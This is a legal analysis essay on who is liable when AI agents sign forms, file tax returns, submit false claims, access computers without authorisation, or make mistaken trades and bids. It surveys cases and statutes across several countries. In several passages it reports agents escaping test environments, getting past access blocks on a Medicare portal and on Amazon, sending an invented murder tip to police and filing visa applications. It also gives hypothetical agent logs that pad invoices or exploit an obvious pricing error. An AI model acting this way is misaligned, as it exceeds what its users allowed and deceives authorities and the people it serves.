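At the patent office, an applicant can lose the whole application because of an unauthorised filing. In October 2022 the office contacted a patent practitioner, Jie Yang, whose signature was on a large number of forms that small applicants use to get lower fees. Someone else had been entering it without her knowledge. Two years later the office terminated about 3,100 applications, as IPWatchdog's *USPTO Says Order Terminating More than 3,000 Applications for Fraudulent Signatures* (2024) reported, even though Yang's registration was valid.

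That scheme was deliberate, however, and the office may treat an AI agent's mistake more leniently. In a USPTO trademark case against a filing firm called Stelcore, the office ruled that improper signatures can't be corrected if they were made to get around the rules, which implies that an honest mistake may be correctable. An agent that types its user's name to finish a job has no such purpose in any ordinary sense, and the user may not have known. But good faith doesn't always protect the supervisor. In *Pasquine v. United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, an assistant had signed a trademark form for a client, believing that the client had approved it. The office's disciplinary branch sent the supervising lawyer three requests for information.

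Better login checks wouldn't prevent this kind of filing. The patent office now requires users to verify their identity, partly to deter fraud, according to the USPTO's *Effective tomorrow*. It also uses two-step logins. These measures keep strangers out, but an agent can work in a session that its user has already opened.

In Britain, the electrician could argue that nobody submitted the return on her behalf, since she hadn't asked anyone to. If HMRC accepted this, she would still have to file a return. If it didn't, she would need to show that she had taken reasonable care, and her best evidence would be the limits she had set on the agent.

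If an AI agent files a tax return with the IRS, the taxpayer could say that the return isn't hers, because American courts generally don't accept a return as valid unless the taxpayer signed it under penalties of perjury. But the tax code presumes that a name on a return is that person's signature until someone proves otherwise, and the evidence she needs would probably be in the logs of the agent's deployer.

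But winning that argument could cost her more than losing it. If the return wasn't hers, she hasn't filed one, and under *Boyle* the original deadline still applies. Suppose the agent sent the return on 10 April and she discovers it in October. If she accepts it, she has filed on time but has to answer for its mistakes, whereas if she disowns it, she may owe a late-filing penalty of up to 25 per cent of the unpaid tax.

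She may also have lost the choice by then. Courts have held spouses to joint returns they never signed when their behaviour showed they had accepted the returns, and the IRS could make a similar argument against someone who had spent the refund. Most people in her position would probably correct the figures without disputing the signature.

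## When is a false claim or unauthorised entry an offence?

To convict someone of making a false claim or breaking into a computer, a prosecutor normally has to prove a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement was false or intending to gain access. If an AI agent makes a false claim that no human knew was false, there may be nobody to convict, although the user will probably have to repay the money. Most of the penalties for late or inaccurate returns, by contrast, can apply to people who never meant to mislead anyone.

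### Three ways of knowing that a claim is false

The False Claims Act is the main US law against cheating the federal government out of money. It is a civil statute, so nobody goes to prison under it. Anyone who "knowingly" presents a false claim for payment, or causes someone else to present one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim (at least $14,308 in 2025). Private people can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. A deployer's employee who noticed false claims in its logs could bring such a suit.

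The Act excludes claims under the federal tax code, so it doesn't apply to the electrician's return. It would apply to the cleaning company if the company cleaned a federal courthouse and its agent sent the monthly invoices. Suppose the agent bills for 1,200 hours when the cleaners worked 900. Any of three states of mind would make the company liable:

- Actual knowledge: the manager sees that the figure is wrong and lets the invoice go.
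- Deliberate ignorance: the manager suspects that the figure is wrong and tells the bookkeeper not to compare it with the timesheets.
- Reckless disregard: the manager knows that the agent often inflates the hours and sends its invoices unchecked.

The government doesn't have to prove that the manager intended to defraud anyone, but it must prove more than an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness.

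The Supreme Court explained these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Pharmacies could charge government health programmes no more than their "usual and customary" prices. Whistleblowers alleged that two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had reported their full retail prices while charging many customers less. A lower court sided with the chains because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" their way, whatever the chains believed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and looked to what the chains actually thought when they submitted the claims. A defendant is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway.

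If the cleaning company knew that its AI agent was padding the hours, it can't escape liability by having a lawyer argue later that the contract could be read to allow them. But a company that honestly trusted a bad agent has a defence. In a footnote, the court left open whether someone can also be reckless about a risk so obvious that they should have noticed it, even if they didn't. That question matters here because many users have never thought about their agent's error rate.

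The phrase "causes to be presented" could also cover the deployer. If the deployer earns a percentage of each invoice and designed the agent to round hours up for that reason, it could be liable even if its customer did not know about the rounding.

### Lying to the government

Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Recklessness about whether the statement is true isn't enough. The statement doesn't have to be a claim for money, so the offence can cover a false answer on a visa form. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison.

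Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes an offence as having committed it. If the electrician tells her agent to "add a van I didn't buy", she is therefore as guilty as if she had filled in the figure herself.

It is a separate crime to wilfully sign a tax return under penalties of perjury without believing it to be true and correct on every material point. Read literally, that could cover the electrician if she signs without looking, but the word "willfully" protects her. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that in tax crimes the word means intentionally violating a known legal duty. The IRS can also charge a civil penalty of 75 per cent of the tax underpaid through fraud, but it must prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

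A benefit claim can be fraud even if no official ever reads it. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive communications, "with or without human intervention". This settled English lawyers' earlier doubts about whether anyone could deceive a machine, which has no beliefs to mislead. The Act has no equivalent rule for statements that a machine composes.

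The person making the representation must be dishonest and must intend a gain or a loss. The statement must also be untrue or misleading, and the person must know that it is or *might be*. Anyone who knows that AI models make mistakes arguably knows that whatever an agent writes might be untrue, so guilt will usually depend on whether the person was dishonest. Since *Ivey v Genting* (2017), courts have first established what the defendant actually knew and believed, and then judged the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Few people would call it dishonest to trust an assistant that has always been accurate. But people might call the electrician dishonest if she had found invented expenses in last year's return and used the same assistant again because it got her a bigger refund.

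### When nobody knew

In the United States, a company is generally responsible for what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs. It is harder to decide what the company knows when each employee knows only some of the facts. Suppose a technician at the cleaning company knows that the agent counts lunch breaks as working time, but the manager who approves the invoices doesn't. A federal appeals court in Boston allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The appeals court in Washington rejected that approach for the False Claims Act in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), because it could make a company liable for "knowing" something that no individual had known.

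An agent's log might contain a line such as "timesheets show 900 hours, entering 1,200". This would be excellent evidence that the claim was false, and if an employee had written it, it would nearly prove the offence. But if a court treats the agent as a tool, the agent has no state of mind that the court can attribute to the company. Gervais and Nay would let the court treat the software's conduct as intentional and hold the company responsible, which would be a new step for criminal law. Under the existing rules, the log matters most if a human read it, because that person then knew the claim was false.

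American courts disagree about whose intent counts, even when a human made the false claim. The IRS normally has three years to reassess a tax return, but has no time limit if the return is fraudulent and was meant to evade tax. In *Allen v. Commissioner* (2007), a tax preparer had claimed false deductions for a delivery driver who did not intend to evade tax himself. The Tax Court held that the preparer's intent was enough to remove the time limit. In *BASR Partnership v. United States* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the intent had to be the taxpayer's own. If the electrician's agent made up a deduction by itself, the return wouldn't meet either test unless someone at the deployer had intended to evade the tax.

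### Repayment without blame

Repayment mostly depends on whether the person was entitled to the money, not on what she knew. In *United States v. Wurts* (1938), a case about a mistaken tax refund, the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal government can sue to recover money it should not have paid. The IRS generally has two years to sue for a mistaken refund, or five if fraud or a misrepresentation of an important fact led to the payment.

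Suppose a British tenant's AI agent claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and enters her rent as £900 instead of £600. She receives £300 a month too much for six months. If she didn't notice the error, she has committed no fraud, but the government can still recover the £1,800. For some older British benefits, the government must first show that the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose an important fact, but an innocent misrepresentation is enough. The civil penalty for a negligent mistake is only £50, so for most people the main cost is repaying money they have already spent.

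Some programmes have more lenient rules. The US Social Security Administration can waive repayment if the recipient was not at fault and recovery would either defeat the purpose of the programme or be unfair. A claimant who never looked at what her agent had sent might struggle to show that she was not at fault.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly and improperly keeps an overpayment is also liable, even if the original claim was honest. If the cleaning company discovers in October that its agent overbilled the courthouse in March, it has to address the overpayment. Logs can also show when the user or deployer found out about the mistake.

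### A site whose owner objects

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Entering a federal agency's non-public computer without authorisation is an offence even if the intruder takes nothing. A company can also sue under the Act, but it must normally have lost at least $5,000.

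A lawsuit of this kind tested whether a customer's permission lets an AI agent into a website whose owner objects. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was disguised as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon had blocked Comet in August 2025, and by its account Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sued that November.

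Earlier case law favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out another company even if users had willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. According to Stockopedia, one judge at the appeal hearing suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, and added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

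On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and that the court held the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. How the assistant works also mattered. According to the passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), it takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. On that description, the customer's own machine deals with Amazon.

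The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people who use agents criminals. Their own interpretation doesn't entirely remove that worry, because if the customer is the one accessing the site, she might also be the one doing so without authorisation. Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog McCarthy was writing for, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users.

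The holding is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. New evidence about the servers could matter a lot because the ruling covers only the record before the judges.

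In the western states, a customer's permission probably protects the company that supplies the agent from a CFAA claim, at least when the agent works through the customer's computer. That permission doesn't oblige the site's owner to let the agent in. Many agents run in the deployer's data centre instead, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) treats a direct connection from the operator's systems as riskier.

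The electrician is entitled to use her own tax account. If she sends an agent when the portal's terms ban automated access, she breaks the terms, but *Power Ventures* also held that this alone doesn't violate the CFAA. Her position gets worse if the authority tells her personally to stop, or if she knows that her agent is getting around a technical block. If the agent does this without her knowledge, she hasn't intended an unauthorised entry. Unlike Amazon, which can close a customer's account, a tax authority can't turn away someone whom the law requires to file.

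### What a prosecutor would have to prove about the 2026 incidents

In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent itself, so it couldn't point to a customer as the person who had entered the portal. The relevant Australian offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added through the *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001). Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Logging into Another Person’s Social Media Account* lists what the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt:

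1. The defendant caused unauthorised access to data, or a change to it.
2. The defendant intended to do so.
3. The defendant knew that the access or change was unauthorised.
4. The data was restricted, meaning that an access control system protected it.

The first and last elements look provable. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI built the agent, ran it and set its task. The agent got past access blocks, which suggests that the data was restricted, and its small test file might count as a change to data. Section 477.2 contains a more serious offence that also covers unauthorised changes. However, it requires recklessness about impairing the computer or its data, and one small file probably impaired nothing.

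Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for a break-in, and the company found the entry only in a later review, which suggests that nobody there knew about it at the time. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, thinks intent could be difficult to prove when a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters. It also expects difficulty collecting evidence across borders. Mallesons said in *Agentic AI* that it knew of no Australian case on liability for an AI agent's actions, so a prosecutor would have no precedent to rely on.

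The Code offers two difficult ways around the problem. First, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If OpenAI's staff knew that agents without safeguards routinely broke into websites when they couldn't find data, that might be enough, but knowing only that it could happen would not be. Second, a court can find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor would want the internal messages about why this agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and about any earlier break-ins.

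American prosecutors would have the same difficulty with the word "intentionally" in the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit's ruling would do little to help OpenAI on access, since a tool with no outside user is presumably its operator's tool.

The false murder tip went to a city police force, so the federal false-statement offence probably doesn't apply. A Pennsylvania offence fits the tip closely, because it covers anyone who pretends to give the police information about a crime while knowing that they have none. The model claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene, and software can't have been there. But Anthropic discovered the tip ten weeks after the model sent it. A prosecutor would have to find a person at the company who knew by 18 July that the test was sending invented information to the police. Evidence that someone had chosen to run the test on live websites would show carelessness,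 which isn't enough for this offence.

The visa applications went to a federal department, so section 1001 could apply to any false statements in them. A prosecutor would still have to show that a person knew the model was submitting the applications. The published facts support only part of the White House's phrase "unauthorized and fraudulent use". Some of the use was clearly unauthorised, but nobody has identified a person who intended to deceive the government.

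### Do repeated warnings make ignorance reckless?

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies could hardly claim not to know what their agents might do. Sparke Helmore lists two early disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI reported that a model had escaped its test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its models. These disclosures could be used to argue that any company that carried on regardless was reckless.

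Even if that is true, it matters only under laws that treat awareness of a risk as enough.

| Law | Mental element | Is awareness of a risk enough? |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act (US, civil) | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Yes, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
| Section 1001 (US) | Knowing and wilful falsehood | No |
| Fraud Act, section 2 (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | Knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, dishonesty, and intent to gain or cause loss | Only for the first part |
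| CFAA, unauthorised entry (US) | Intentional access without authorisation | No |
| Criminal Code, section 478.1 (Australia) | Intention, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | No |

Warnings therefore matter most in US cases where money is at stake. Even then, a court is unlikely to find someone reckless just for having seen a notice that an AI product can make mistakes, since nearly every AI product carries one. But a deployer that knows from a test that its model gets a third of tax calculations wrong, and uses it unchecked to work out what the government owes its customers, is conscious of a substantial risk. The electrician has probably never heard of the test. A specific alert would count against her much more heavily than a general notice if, for example, the assistant displayed "This doesn't match your bank statement" and she tapped "send" anyway.

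Where a crime requires knowledge, US prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The court said that recklessness is not enough. A company that is slow to search its transcripts doesn't meet the second condition, but it could if it told its engineers to stop searching because of what they might find.

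The dates also weaken the argument for most of the 2026 incidents. The Medicare entry, the murder tip and the first visa application all came before the July disclosures. The argument that the company had been warned is strongest for the other 19 visa applications, which came in August, after Anthropic had told the public that its models had reached real systems during tests. But those disclosures concerned cybersecurity tests that somebody had wrongly connected to the internet, and Anthropic could reply that they gave it no particular reason to expect visa applications. That reply would be much less convincing if the same thing happened again in 2027.

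Relying on warnings has an awkward side effect. A company that searches millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds has supplied the evidence of its own awareness, while a competitor that never looked can plead ignorance. Wilful blindness catches the competitor only if it suspected something. (An offence of failing to prevent such acts, which a later section discusses, would depend less on what anyone knew.)

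## When can a deal or payment made by mistaken software be undone?

An innocent mistake is rarely a crime, but the mistaken deal may still stand. In most English-speaking countries, a party that makes a mistake about a contract, called a unilateral mistake, is usually bound by the contract unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. Many American courts also release the mistaken party if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. UETA's special rule for individuals doesn't cover errors by their own software, so users of AI agents depend on this general law. It is hard to apply when two programs made the deal and neither owner knew about it at the time.

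### A trade at 250 times the market price

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, meaning that its software constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. The software copied its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the software, which lost its price feed and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

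Over the next six days the number of old orders fell. On 19 April so few were left that the exchange's computer calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software needed at least one price to work from. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the exchange supplied none. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for roughly 3,093 bitcoin; at the market rate, it would have received about 12.

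Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, citing a term that made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but hadn't given users enough notice for the statement to become part of the contract. So it had to rely on the law of mistake.

### What the programmer knew

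The two customers had believed they were buying at roughly the market price. Four of the five judges held that this wasn't a mistake about the terms of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as written, and the customers' error was to assume that the exchange would not break down. That was nearly enough to decide the case, but the judges also considered what B2C2 had known.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything that he or anyone else running the program learned between then and the trade.

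On the evidence, Boonen had no such knowledge. He had lowered the fallback price from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. The trial judge found this the most troubling part of the case, but decided that the programming was opportunistic and not sinister. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

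Two academics, Low and Mik, had complained that the trial judge's approach expected programmers to have the foresight of Nostradamus. The majority replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He found this easy to answer, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

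Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades because nobody had shown that cancelling would harm B2C2 or an outsider. That may have been a little generous to Quoine, since B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 didn't raise those sales as an objection, however.

The majority's best point is that both sides had chosen to trade by machine and could have bargained for a right to review the trades. That reasoning is fair to professional traders but much less fair to a citizen who has to use a government website on terms she can't change. Mance's test would suit her better, but it requires a reasonably clear idea of the normal price, which is easier to establish for ether than for cleaning twelve schools.

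### Why the test suits a fixed program better than an AI agent

The majority confined their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's software quoted a price of 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed in 10, so a court could trace the price to a person and ask what he had been thinking. The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

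Suppose a city sells its old vehicles online and lists a $38,000 van for $380. The electrician has told her assistant to buy a van if it finds a bargain. It buys this one overnight, and its log includes the line "Price is probably a typing error, order before they correct it."

If the electrician had written that line herself, the city could cancel the sale. But an AI agent wrote it, so the majority's question has no good answer. The developer trained a model that can shop for anything, the deployer added general instructions, and the electrician was asleep. None of them set a price or knew about the listing. If the court looks only at what they knew, the electrician gets the van for $380, even though the agent wrote in its log that the price was probably wrong.

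A court could avoid this result by considering what whoever was running the agent knew, as the majority allowed. But that would help the city only if the electrician read the log before the sale went through. Mance's approach leads to a better result, because any reasonable buyer would have realised that $380 was a mistake. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law does too, because it depends on what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known.

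The programmer test can also fail when the agent itself makes the mistake. A court normally compares what a party meant to offer with what it did offer. If the cleaning company told its agent to "bid whatever will win", nobody at the company had a figure in mind, so the court has nothing to compare the bid with.

### Wrong prices in online shops

Courts find unilateral mistake, where only one side is mistaken, much easier to handle when people place the orders. An employee of Digilandmall, an online shop in Singapore, accidentally uploaded a training template to its website, which listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66. According to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, an article on the case, 784 people ordered more than 4,000 printers before the shop noticed. Six of them ordered 1,606 printers, worth S$6.2 million, for about S$106,000 and sued when the shop refused to deliver.

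In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for the shop, but only on the ground of unilateral mistake, because the buyers knew the price was wrong. A court may find such knowledge without a confession if the buyer was probably aware of the error, judging by his experience and by what a reasonable person would have realised. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge.

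Under German law, a person can generally rescind a declaration that differs from what they meant, even if the other side suspected nothing. But they may have to compensate the other side for losses from relying on the deal.

On 26 January 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a shop rescind a sale made at a price that software had got wrong (case VIII ZR 79/04). According to Ackermann (2013), an employee set the price of a notebook computer at €2,650 and entered it correctly, but after software transferred it to the shop's website, it appeared as €245. A customer bought the computer at that price and received it. The court let the shop recover the computer because a fault in passing on the price had the same effect as a slip of the pen. OLG Düsseldorf's *Vertragsschluss beim Online Kauf* reports another case, in which a German court didn't need to decide whether someone had mistyped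 the price or the transfer had garbled it.

An AI agent that garbles a price it was given would fit these cases well, but one that miscalculates the price itself would not, because German law treats an error in expressing a price differently from a hidden error in calculating it. If the cleaning company types "€90,000" and the agent enters €9,000, the company can probably rescind. If the agent sets the price too low because it wrongly calculates that the job takes a tenth of the usual hours, the company probably can't rescind, at least under this rule.

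### When a trading firm's software goes wrong

Trading firms have lost far more than shops and have usually had to bear most of the loss themselves. In late July 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly, which revived an old, defective function in its system. According to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, on 1 August the system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, another of its systems had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

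Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market-access rule. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicates and orders above preset financial limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Lacking those controls was itself the offence, so the SEC did not have to show that Knight meant to flood the market. The law of mistake, by contrast, depends on what somebody knew.

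Mizuho Securities recovered part of its loss on a mistaken order from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. On 8 December 2005, an employee of the firm meant to sell one share in the company J:COM for ¥610,000 but offered 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. Only 14,500 shares existed. The terminal displayed a warning that the price was outside the limits, and the employee pressed Enter twice to continue.

Mizuho tried to cancel 85 seconds later, but a bug in the exchange's system blocked the cancellation. The Tokyo Stock Exchange apologised in *To all investors and concerned parties* for having first blamed Mizuho for the failed cancellation. Exchange staff had spotted the order within about a minute and telephoned Mizuho, but they didn't halt trading. Mizuho bought back as many shares as it could and lost nearly ¥40 billion.

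In 2013 the Tokyo High Court held the exchange liable for failing to halt trading, but not for the bug. Sumida, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, explains that the exchange's rules made it liable only for deliberate wrongs or gross negligence. The bug didn't qualify because it had caused no trouble for over five years and might have been hard to find. The court deducted 30 per cent for Mizuho's own carelessness, including its lack of any limit on the number of shares in an order, and awarded it ¥10.7 billion. That was about a quarter of the ¥41.5 billion Mizuho had claimed, and the case ended only in September 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

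On 12 December 2013, a worker at a software supplier for HanMag, a small Korean broker, typed "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365" in a formula for interest. The error removed the price limits from HanMag's trading program. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, the program offered to sell an option for 0.51 points that it could have sold for 32.5. HanMag lost about 46.2 billion won (some $45 million) in 143 seconds, as Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reported, and went bankrupt as a result.

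Most of the firms that had profited gave the money back. Cassia Capital, a Singapore company, kept about 36 billion won, and HanMag's trustee sued it for 10 billion of that. Korean law lets a party rescind a contract over an important mistake, but a grossly negligent party can do so only if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The Supreme Court of Korea ruled against the trustee in *2017다227264 부당이득금* (2023). It found HanMag grossly negligent because the firm had a legal duty to check its orders and had let an unlicensed supplier enter figures that affected them. It also found that Cassia was not shown to have exploited the mistake, since Cassia had submitted many of its orders before the market opened and had traded in the same way before and after that day. The court held that an unusual price doesn't by itself prove that the other side exploited a mistake.

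The trustee also had to repay the exchange 41.1 billion won that the exchange had paid out on HanMag's behalf. Other brokers lost part of what they had paid into the exchange's shared default fund, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*. In a case involving a different kind of error, Samsung Securities issued shares by mistake, and its share price fell by up to 11.7 per cent when some employees sold them. Korean courts made the firm compensate an outside investor, the National Pension Service, for half of its assessed losses, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

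HanMag's case is a bad precedent for anyone who lets an AI agent deal without limits. A Korean court might well call it gross negligence to let an agent spend any amount unchecked. An individual who relied on a well-known consumer product would have a better argument, because the court judges care by what someone in their position would normally do.

### How exchanges cancel trades

The trading cases took up to ten years. US exchanges avoid most such lawsuits with rules that let officials cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade within hours. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has a similar rule for off-exchange trades in listed shares.

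Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an official compares the price of the trade with a reference price, usually that of the last sale. Outside normal trading hours, a trade in a single share is clearly erroneous if the difference is at least:

- 20 per cent for a share worth up to $25
- 10 per cent for a share worth more than $25 and up to $50
- 6 per cent for a share worth more than $50

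So if a $40 share sells for $36 in the evening, the official can cancel the trade, regardless of what either firm involved knew. Other factors, such as news about the company, may affect the decision. The official normally has to act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and at the latest before trading starts the next day. The firms can usually appeal.

Officials can cancel far fewer trades during normal hours, because the market's computers already block most trades outside a moving band around recent prices. Officials mainly review trades made when the band was missing or when a technical fault let a trade through. A 2022 SEC notice made this narrower approach permanent.

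These rules protect the market more than the firm that made the mistake. When Knight's system malfunctioned, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by 30 per cent or more, and Knight was bound by the rest. A trader who buys at a slightly odd price needs to know quickly whether the deal will stand, because she may sell the shares again within seconds.

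The rules work because shares have a public price from a moment earlier and everyone in the market has accepted the rules in advance. Quoine had its own cancellation clause but had not properly told its customers about it.

### Mistaken bids for public contracts

Public buyers were dealing with mistaken bids long before exchanges had to deal with faulty software. In *Moffett, Hodgkins & Clarke Co. v. Rochester* (1900), the US Supreme Court released a company from its bid to a city because the price contained clerical errors and the company had promptly pointed them out. The city had still tried to hold the company to the bid.

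The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the US government has been rewriting since 2025, turned this idea into a procedure for sealed bids. Suppose the cleaning company's agent bids $9,000 to clean a group of federal offices and every other bidder asks for about $90,000. The official in charge, the contracting officer, must examine the bids for mistakes. If she suspects one, she must point out the suspected mistake and ask the company to confirm its price.

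What the company can do then depends on its evidence:

- If the slip is obvious from the bid itself, such as a misplaced decimal point, the contracting officer can correct it once the company has confirmed what it meant.
- If clear and convincing evidence shows both that there was a mistake and what the company meant to bid, the agency can allow a correction. If the corrected bid would push out a lower bidder, the evidence has to come mostly from the bid and the invitation themselves.
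- If the company can show that it made a mistake but not what it meant to bid, the agency can let it withdraw.

The high standard of proof protects the other bidders. Once the bids are open, a company that bid far below everyone else has a reason to claim a mistake it didn't make and raise its price to just below the next offer.

After the award, relief is much harder to get. The company normally has to show that both sides made the mistake, or that its own mistake was so apparent that the contracting officer should have suspected it. Courts also limit relief to clerical or arithmetical errors, such as multiplying wrongly, and misreadings of the specifications. They don't grant it for poor business judgment, such as assuming that cleaners could work twice as fast as they can.

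The procedure for confirming a price works only if the request reaches a person. If it goes to an inbox that an AI agent manages, the agent may reply that $9,000 is correct, and a company that has confirmed its price after a clear warning will find it very hard to get out of the deal later.

The company also has to prove the mistake. Human bidders normally submit their worksheets, and an agent's log could serve the same purpose. If the log lists twelve offices at $7,500 each and the form lists $9,000, the agent evidently dropped a zero from an intended bid of $90,000. If the log contains only the final figure, running the agent again won't help much, because it may produce a different price each time. The company might then be able to withdraw its bid but not correct it.

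The distinction between slips and bad judgment is the hardest to apply. If the agent left out window cleaning, it may have misread the specifications, or it may have decided that the windows could wait. A court can ask a human estimator which it was. An agent will also answer if asked, but its answer may not describe what happened.

Other countries have comparable safeguards. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, a public body that wants to reject an abnormally low bid must first let the supplier show that it can do the work at that price, which gives the supplier a chance to notice the error. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 (case X ZR 32/14) on a bid of about €455,000 for road repairs when the next bid was about €621,000. The bidder had told the state of Lower Saxony about its calculation error before the state accepted the bid. The court held that the state could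 not insist on the price or claim its extra costs from the bidder. German law can therefore protect a bidder from its own calculation error if the error is serious and the public buyer knows about it.

### Overpaid taxes and fees

A taxpayer who has paid too much doesn't have to show that the tax authority knew about the mistake, because tax isn't an agreement, but she does have to claim in time. If the electrician were American and her agent reported an income of $41,000 when she had earned $4,100, she could file an amended return and claim a refund of the extra tax. She would have to do so within three years of filing the original return or two years of paying the tax, whichever is later. If the IRS refused, she would generally have two years from that decision to sue.

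Courts apply these limits strictly. In *United States v. Brockamp* (1997), two people had each sent the IRS several thousand dollars that they didn't owe. One suffered from senility and the other from alcoholism, and the refund claims came years late. The Supreme Court held that judges could not extend the deadline out of fairness. Congress then created an exception for people whose serious medical conditions leave them unable to manage their finances. The exception doesn't cover mistakes by an AI agent, so a user who doesn't look at her returns for four years has probably lost the money.

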